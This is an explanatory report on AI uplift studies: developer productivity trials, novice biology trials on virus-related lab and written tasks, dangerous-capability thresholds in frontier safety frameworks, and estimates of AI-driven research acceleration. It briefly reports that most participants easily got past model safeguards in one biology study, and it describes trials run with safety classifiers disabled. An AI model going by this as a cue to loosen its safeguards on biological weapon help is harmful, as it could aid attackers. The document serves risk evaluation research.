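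*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger effects within the data. The estimated speed-up was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. Developers can therefore predict to some extent where AI will help, which makes it more likely that the tasks they held back had larger gains. But reanalysis can't recover the times for tasks that developers didn't submit.

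Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slower tasks, the average time without AI is too low. Developers also worked on other things while an agent was running. Someone who supervises two tasks at once for two hours and records two hours for each logs four hours for two hours of work, which hides much of the benefit of AI.

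METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and these problems mostly support that. But a large saving in time can overstate what AI is worth. The developer in the example might never have spent 20 hours on either of the two big tasks. AI would then have produced two extra pieces of work, which may be worth much less than the 36 hours it appears to save. METR's survey separates speed from value by asking about the "value" of the work as well as the speed. The quality of the work can differ too, since some developers in the trial wrote different amounts of documentation and testing code when they had AI.

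METR listed several ways to redesign the experiment. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from choosing tasks strategically, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. Giving everyone the same fixed task would prevent them from withholding tasks.

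### One model against the next

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a November 2026 pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a reported speed-up of 1.8 times. These times include only active human work, so the speed-up in total elapsed time could be larger or smaller.

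The design avoids the main problems of the earlier trial, because participants don't have to give up AI and can't leave out an inconvenient task. But it also measures something different. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with ordinary software. It also can't show how much the people contributed, because the models weren't run alone.

Like TasteVal's compute multiplier, the 1.8 could reflect only a small difference in results if people with Opus 4.6 had almost stopped improving by the eighth hour. The running times at eight hours would show how much better the work was.

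A pilot with one task can't show whether the same ratio holds for other research. Making a script faster suits AI especially well, because each change produces a number that shows whether it worked. The groups also had different people, so a few exceptional programmers in one group could shift the ratio. So could familiarity, since someone used to one model may need time to learn what the other does well.

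Repeating such comparisons could give a running measure of progress. If three generations of models each made people 1.8 times as fast as the one before, the combined speed-up would be about 5.8 times. But *We need to get serious about uplift studies* points out that people's tasks change as models improve. Engineers once spent much of their time building basic parts of web pages by hand, then largely stopped when a model could do it. AI companies also have a strong incentive to train their next model on whatever engineers are currently paid to do. Multiplying speed-ups on those tasks would exaggerate the gain across all of an engineer's work.

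### Is work without AI still ordinary work?

For many programmers, working without AI is no longer normal. By February 2026, Claude Code was writing about 4% of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, according to METR, and it is only one such tool. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, reports that contributors at Anthropic merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, because people write more code when it takes less effort. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

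An employer who wants to know whether AI can replace a programmer should therefore compare it with a programmer who uses AI. An AI that beats someone working the way programmers did in 2022 may still be worse than the person the employer would hire.

A baseline without AI remains useful as a fixed unit. If the human comparison group gets better tools every year, an AI has to improve every year just to remain "as good as a professional", and a reader can't tell how much it has improved. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests measuring tasks in the hours an engineer without AI would have needed in 2022. Its example is a simple JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours. If an engineer with a current agent can build one in ten hours, the pair is eight times as fast as the 2022 engineer.

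New measurements in that unit are hard to get. Old records are best if researchers timed people carefully and the tasks never entered a model's training data. METR's time-horizon tasks are a good candidate, but AI can now complete many of them alone, so they are of little use for measuring what a person adds. For newer tasks, someone has to estimate the time or find people willing to work without AI.

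Even people who are willing to work without AI may have lost some of their skill. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who has relied on an agent for a year may have forgotten commands and methods they once used every day. If researchers time this person without AI, they may record a slower time than the same person would have managed in 2022, and so overestimate how much AI has gained on people. A few days of practice without AI before the test would reduce this error but make recruitment even harder.

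## How much do novices gain from AI help?

The developers in METR's trials already knew how to do their work, so AI mainly affected how fast they did it. For novices, AI may determine whether they succeed.

### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI helps untrained people repair a hospital ventilator. They recruit 200 novices and randomly assign each to a group with the AI or a control group without it. If people chose their own group, the keenest might all choose the AI, and the researchers could mistake the effect of their enthusiasm for the effect of the AI.

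The control group uses its ordinary resources, which in Anthropic's trials means the internet. The researchers set the same time period for both groups in advance, so that they can't stop the trial when the gap between the groups happens to be large. Where possible, the graders don't know which group produced the work, because a grader who expects the AI to help may score its users more generously.

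Participants always know whether they have an AI. Some in the control group may be disappointed and try less hard, which would inflate the measured uplift.

### Three times or four percentage points?

Suppose 2 of the 100 people in the control group repair the ventilator, and 6 of the 100 people with AI do. Researchers can describe this result in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
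| Absolute gain | 6% − 2% | 4 percentage points |
| Ratio of success rates | 6% / 2% | 3 times |
| Odds ratio | (6/94) / (2/98) | 3.1 |
| Share of the gap to experts closed, if experts succeed 42% of the time | 4 / 40 | 10% |

A headline could truthfully report a rise from 2% to 6% by saying that AI tripled the success rate or that 94% of people with AI still failed. The absolute gain is more useful for estimating harm because it gives the number of extra successes, here four for every 100 people who try. A rise from 50% to 54% adds the same number, but the ratio is only 1.08. The ratio is also unstable when few people in the control group succeed. One more success in that group would have cut it from 3 to 2.

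The odds ratio compares successes per failure between the two groups. It is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but a rise from 30% to 60% doubles the success rate and gives an odds ratio of 3.5.

Time saved is harder to measure when many people fail to finish. If AI lets weaker participants finish in the last week, the average time of those who finish may rise even though AI slowed nobody down. Researchers can avoid this by counting people who never finished as having used the whole period.

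The difference between 2 and 6 successes could also be luck. If the AI had no effect and eight people succeeded in total, at least six of them would be in the AI group about one time in seven. Researchers would need roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 2% to 6%.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, a research organization in Massachusetts ran an in-person randomized trial of AI in biology. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

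The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. About 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biology-related fields, a third from other sciences and the rest mostly from the humanities. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks that represented stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts.

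The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post questions. Filters blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers turned off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

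The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
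| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 17.2 (1.5 to 31.8) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |

Only five people in the control group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. There is no evidence here that AI helped people finish, but the interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

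Other evidence suggests a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The last row of the table calls for some caution, although it looks like the clearest evidence. It excludes people who stopped attending, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. The statistical test was also one-sided, for a benefit only, which makes a significant result easier to get.

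### Up to 13 hours at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains. The team, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, gave 57 novices tasks from eight biology tests, with time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours per task.

Ten of the participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to do a coding task, usually just one each, with or without AI. This study was only partly randomized, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both biology studies, calls them both randomized trials.

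The control condition allowed ordinary web searches without AI summaries. The AI condition added access to several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These models had safeguards, but 89.6% of users showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

The paper's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but it labels the interval as one for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5 and a gain of about 12 percentage points.

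| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices with AI outscored the experts on both tests. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The extra time may explain some of the novices' lead, though novices without AI gained little from it.

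### Why do the two studies disagree?

An AI can answer a written question itself, and the novice only has to pass the answer on. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the models scored 60.5% and novices using AI scored 42.2%. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice. Both groups at Active Site named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like.

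Lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation, because the AI systems also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task. Before the lab work, participants had to choose suitable materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right ones, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

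Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the hands-on part may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. But the 29 may have been the more capable participants, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% suggests. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

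The DNA task also limited the trial's main result, because people had to complete it to complete all three core tasks. Only 12 people did so with AI, compared with 14 without, so the AI group's better results in growing cells had little chance to affect the combined outcome. Zhang and colleagues scored each test separately, so failing one didn't affect the score on another.

The one test on which Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI shows how much the control group's resources matter. They gave both groups a published paper that explained the method behind the task. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finding the right source may be a large part of how AI helps novices, and here the researchers had already provided it.

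### A two-day trial by a developer

AI developers run their own uplift trials, usually on a smaller scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes one that Anthropic reported in a system card, the safety report a company publishes with a model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

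Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and report that it contributed to the decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic called that step precautionary because it could not clearly rule out the risk.

A trial with groups this small can detect only large effects. If scores typically vary by 20 percentage points between people, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups of nine is about 20 points in each direction. The graders also judged written plans, and someone who writes a convincing plan may not be able to carry it out. McCaslin and colleagues think the trial could be valuable but warn that its value may be limited if outsiders can't scrutinize the method.

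### What happens as the control group learns?

A control group has little time to learn in two days. Over eight weeks, novices in the group practice, watch videos and correct their mistakes, so their performance can change a great deal.

AI could raise people's starting point, speed up their learning or raise the level they finally reach. Suppose the control group starts at 10 out of 100, can eventually reach 70, and closes a quarter of the remaining gap each week. After n weeks, its score is 70 − 60 × 0.75ⁿ. The table compares this group with three others that each get a different kind of help from AI.

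| Group | Start | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10 | 25 | 36 | 51 | 64 | 69 |
| AI raises the starting score to 40 | 40 | 48 | 53 | 61 | 67 | 70 |
| AI doubles the share of the gap closed each week | 10 | 40 | 55 | 66 | 70 | 70 |
| AI raises the final level to 90 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 65 | 82 | 89 |

A study lasting a few hours would correctly show an uplift of 30 points over that time in the first AI group and almost none in the other two. An eight-week study would also correctly show uplifts of 3, 6 and 18 points in the same three groups over its longer period.

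In Active Site's preliminary exercise on measuring small amounts of liquid, half of the AI group had succeeded after about two days and half of the control group after three. By the end, the groups' success rates were about four percentage points apart. AI seems to have sped up learning on this task without changing the final success rate much.

In the cell-growing task, half of the AI group had succeeded after 31 days and half of the control group after 45. That 14-day difference is somewhat misleading because only 55% of the control group ever succeeded, so a few more or fewer successes would have shifted its halfway point a lot. When everyone is counted, including those who never finished, the AI group was faster by an average of six days, with an interval of one to 11 days. The AI group was still ahead when the trial ended, and only a longer trial could show whether the control group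 would catch up.

Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer every 30 minutes. Scores with AI improved over time on most tests, while scores without it stayed largely flat. The control group might still have learned the subject with more time, since most of the questions allowed only 90 minutes and people could stop early if they felt they had made no progress.

AI can also get in the way of learning. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors. One found tentative signs that a little math practice with AI might help struggling middle schoolers, but in the other, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and hurt their grades. Someone who lets an AI do the thinking may finish early tasks quickly but struggle when the AI makes a mistake. Researchers could check for this by giving both the AI group and the control group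 a final task without AI. For misuse, though, performance with AI matters more, because an attacker can usually keep using it.

### Do student volunteers resemble the people in threat models?

Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Active Site's participants fit that description fairly well, since nearly nine in ten studied a science or technical subject. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100, so they were probably quicker learners than most people.

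An attacker's motivation is harder to match in a study. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and Zhang and colleagues paid $28 or $50 an hour. A determined attacker might work much harder, study at night and ask a biologist for help, whereas Active Site banned outside study and messages to other people. But Active Site also provided the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. These differences affect how often novices succeed, but they could make the uplift from AI larger or smaller.

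Dropout probably did not distort the Active Site comparison much. Of the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions, 12 were in the control group and 13 had AI. The main analysis counted their unfinished tasks as failures. This would have exaggerated the benefit of AI if the control group had lost many more people.

Practice with AI may have made a larger difference. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had tested AI systems or written prompts for them before. Active Site's participants had their four-hour course, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Heavy use may not help, but people who are stuck also tend to ask more questions. METR (2026), in a post by a co-author of the trial, points out that such trials measure both what a model can do and how well people use it, and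 that many participants may be slow to learn.

The Active Site trial also reveals little about how much AI helps the most capable novices. Nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks, five of them without AI. This shows that a few people with little training can get much further than the rest, but nine is too few to show whether AI helps such people more or less than average. The tasks were also separate and simplified, so completing them doesn't mean that these nine could have built a dangerous virus.

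Even a precise success rate would not directly measure the risk of an attack, which also requires intent, materials and secrecy. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be only twice as high if a repeat trial found a fivefold uplift.

Larger trials would help with the small sample sizes, but they are slow to organize. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster written tests that developers run on each new model. Most of the cost is fixed, so once researchers have recruited the participants, they can add another model fairly easily, though each added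 model would still need enough users for researchers to detect a difference.

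## Which humans do dangerous-capability thresholds name?

An uplift trial can show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold only if its participants resemble the people the threshold describes. Most thresholds describe those people in a few words, and some mention no people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published safety frameworks. The table covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

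Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, in effect since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, requires safeguards before release at the "High" level and also during development at the "Critical" level. The Google DeepMind entries use the company's September 2025 wording.

| Threshold | Person named or implied | Compared with | Experience, time, cost or tools |
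|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Not stated | For example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A "well-resourced team" that lacks a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Recent PhDs from top programs, millions of dollars |
| Anthropic, AI research (replacement) | All its research scientists and engineers | The same staff | Cost within a factor of five |
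| Anthropic, AI research (acceleration) | Nobody | Rates of progress without much AI help | Double the rate |
| OpenAI, biological or chemical, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Unlimited access to those tools |
| OpenAI, biological or chemical, Critical | An "expert", or nobody if the AI works alone | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Nobody | Existing limits on the scale of attacks | Not stated |
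| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody | Not stated | The AI works without human help or from a high-level goal |
| OpenAI, AI research, High | A "mid-career research engineer" assisting each researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | A "superhuman" research scientist, or nobody | The pace of progress in 2024 | One-fifth of the time, for several months |
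| Google DeepMind, biological or chemical | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Nobody | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Any Google team working to improve AI, or nobody | That team, or historical rates of progress | Roughly equal cost |
| EU code, chemical, biological and cyber | Malicious actors of unspecified skill | Not stated | Not stated |

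Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The EU code asks developers to define their own capability levels for each risk, so each developer also chooses which people to compare its model with.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) added "tracked" capability levels in some areas alongside the "critical" ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

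### Help for novices and for trained people

A software engineer with no biology training fits Anthropic's description of a basic technical background but may not fit OpenAI's, because OpenAI requires the background to be relevant. A film graduate fits neither description. Neither company specifies how much practice the person has had, so a biology graduate could have grown cells every week for two years or only twice in a course. Active Site's limit of two weeks of hands-on experience was much more specific.

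OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 excludes ChatGPT and everything released after it. Fixing the year keeps small gains between releases from adding up unnoticed, the problem described earlier. But researchers can't fully recreate 2021 conditions for a control group, because even if they block AI tools, as Active Site did, they can't block the guides and AI-written pages that have appeared online since.

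Anthropic doesn't specify a comparison for known weapons, and neither company says how much help is enough to meet its threshold. A rise in success from 2% to 6%, as in the ventilator example, might or might not count as "significant" help.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is unusually precise. It applies if a well-funded team of recent PhDs could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of the world's leading specialists. Footnotes put the number of such specialists in the hundreds and define "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The claim is clear but very hard to test directly, because a developer would have to recruit baseliners from this small group and could not safely ask them to design a weapon. The 2025 version of the threshold referred instead to moderately resourced state programs.

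In OpenAI's corresponding threshold, the person is just an "expert", which could mean a new PhD or someone with 20 years in the relevant specialty. Even specialists varied greatly in what they knew on the virology tests described earlier.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, distinguished amateurs from experts, but by September 2025 the company was describing people by their resources. Resources differ from skill, since a group with money can hire a biologist. An uplift trial with students measures how much AI helps people who lack skill, so assessing a threshold about resources would require additional evidence.

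The cyber thresholds mostly don't refer to people. OpenAI's High level covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", which evaluators can test on simulated networks without a human baseline. Human ability still matters indirectly, because a target's difficulty depends on how well its defenders secured it. OpenAI also refers to "existing bottlenecks" on attacks. One obvious bottleneck is the shortage of skilled attackers, but OpenAI does not specify how skilled or fast those attackers are.

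### From one junior researcher to a whole laboratory

Anthropic's AI-research threshold used to refer to a much less experienced person. In March 2025 the company separated two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

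To meet the threshold by replacement, an AI must now be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. That is far harder than doing a junior researcher's job, because senior staff also decide which questions are worth studying. An AI could also meet the threshold by acceleration, if it made all the researchers much faster, even if it couldn't replace any of them.

OpenAI's High threshold for AI research combines replacement with uplift. A model meets it if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI does not define "mid-career" in years. The effect would also depend on how well the researchers delegate, which takes practice with a person as well as with an AI. A direct test, which few companies would want to pay for, would give some researchers a human assistant and others the model, then compare their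 results over several months.

The thresholds also limit how much an AI can cost and still count as a replacement. An AI that did a team's work at three times the price would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly equal cost.

### How developers test against the thresholds

Anthropic's 2023 policy specified test tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A year later the company acknowledged that it had replaced the original tasks and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Since October 2024 it has instead required an overall argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, on the grounds that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious.

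A benchmark cutoff is most useful while models fail it. If an AI can't complete a four-hour research task, it can't replace a research team. Once it succeeds, the developer needs stronger evidence, because research also includes work that takes months and has no clear answer.

In biology, developers rely on the expert baselines and novice uplift trials described earlier, including the small trials Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.

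For AI research, Anthropic has also surveyed its own staff about their model use. Its February 2026 risk report drew on that survey, internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In its original review, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also cited its earlier research on how poorly people estimate AI's effect on their work. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

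Survey results also depend on how researchers summarize them. In a system card that wunan discussed on LessWrong, the most active users of an Anthropic model reported a median uplift of two times and a mean of more than three times. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic did not disclose what question its staff answered in a later survey or how long they spent on it. "Productive" could mean writing code faster, finishing more projects or producing more valuable research.

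When such evidence is inconclusive, developers may treat a threshold as possibly crossed. After rating GPT-5.6 Sol as High, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model. This is weaker than finding that the model had reached that level, but waiting for proof could leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

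### Anthropic's November finding

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. An earlier version of the filing said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based its judgment on its general pace of progress and the models it expects to build, not on the performance of its existing models.

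The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses one model, while the filing concerns the pace of research that Anthropic expects in future. The policy allows for both, since it counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

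Acting on expectations makes sense because it can take several model releases to distinguish a lasting acceleration from one unusually good model, and by then AI may be advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. OpenAI addresses the same problem by listing both a "leading indicator" (a superhuman research agent) and a "lagging indicator" (progress at five times the 2024 pace). The disadvantage of acting on expectations is that outsiders can't test them, especially when they depend on unreleased models.

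When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it, but does not automatically require a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the 2026 rewrite turned some of the company's earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

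### Why acceleration needs a past rate

Unlike a test of laboratory skill, which compares an AI with a person, a test of acceleration compares the current pace of progress with an earlier one. Suppose an index of AI capabilities rises by 10 points in 2023, 10 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The 2026 pace is 2.4 times that of 2024 and twice the average of the previous three years, but only 1.5 times that of 2025, so whether it counts as a doubling depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison.

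Anthropic's policy requires double the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and double the fastest rate it has seen sustained without them over at least three generations of models. In the example, if AI was already doing much of the research in 2025, that year can't serve as the yardstick, and the ratio is 2.4. If AI was contributing little and the 2025 pace was sustained for long enough, the ratio is 1.5. The company therefore has to decide when AI's contribution became significant before it can calculate the acceleration.

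Doubling the rate of progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives an example in which a year of ordinary progress triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who write code twice as fast will not necessarily double the rate of progress, because they may have to wait just as long for chips to run their experiments.

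Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which some readers took to mean doubled productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. In July it added that constant or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, reasoning that a steady trend gives little reason to expect further acceleration. AI could therefore do most of the research without crossing the threshold if other sources of progress were declining. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

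Progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research, so Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures and attributed this to reasoning models.

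### METR's assessment

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period and relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

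| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that much of the wider range comes from different assumptions about how benchmark difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The baseline is also uncertain. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. But if AI tools were already speeding up research then, comparing with progress before AI help would give a higher ratio.

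METR dated unreleased models by when most employees gained access to them, to measure progress inside the company rather than the timing of launches. Including these newer models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. The estimates cover well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far they apply to broader work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

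Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on a small difference near a cutoff. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor overall, and METR calculated from one of its main indicators that the figure was 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from mid-July models was low but says they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

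### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears on Anthropic's threshold, which also requires that continuing the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

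Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. The objection concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments, as distinct from the compute that trains the final models. If AI helps researchers test more ideas, the company has a reason to buy more compute for testing them, and some of the resulting progress comes from that compute. Tadepalli illustrates this with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

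software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labor includes the work of both people and AI. If labor and research compute both double, the rate of progress doubles too, but doubling labor alone would have raised it by only 46%. Whether the rest of the increase counts as AI's contribution depends partly on why the question is being asked. The company bought the extra compute because AI made it more useful, but someone deciding whether to regulate compute would want to count it separately. A share somewhat below half could still be "substantial" under Anthropic's policy.

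The formula also shows why staff surveys can't replace a measure of progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If labor had increased twelvefold with research compute unchanged, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast, roughly double METR's estimate. Doubling the pace of progress would take only about 3.5 times as much labor. The staff may have overestimated the benefit, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, or had in mind tasks that AI does especially well. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

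## How far can the choice of yardstick move a threshold verdict?

Many capability thresholds depend on how people perform, either in their wording or through the tests developers use to check them. Anthropic's acceleration threshold instead compares one rate of progress with another. When a threshold is a number of hours of human work, we can calculate how many months the choice of human comparison group moves the crossing date. The main frameworks don't currently set thresholds as time horizons, though Anthropic once defined its test tasks by the hours an expert would need.

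### From human times to dates

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once an AI's 50% time horizon reaches H hours. If the horizon is now h₀ and doubles every D months, it will be h₀·2^(t/D) after t months, so it reaches H when

t = D·log₂(H/h₀)

Now suppose every human time should have been k times as long. The AI passes the same tasks as before, but each one counts for k times as many hours, so the horizon today is k·h₀. The crossing date moves earlier by

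shift = D·log₂(k)

If the human times should have been k times shorter, the date moves later by the same amount. The formula for the shift contains neither H nor h₀, so the shift is the same whether the threshold is near or far.

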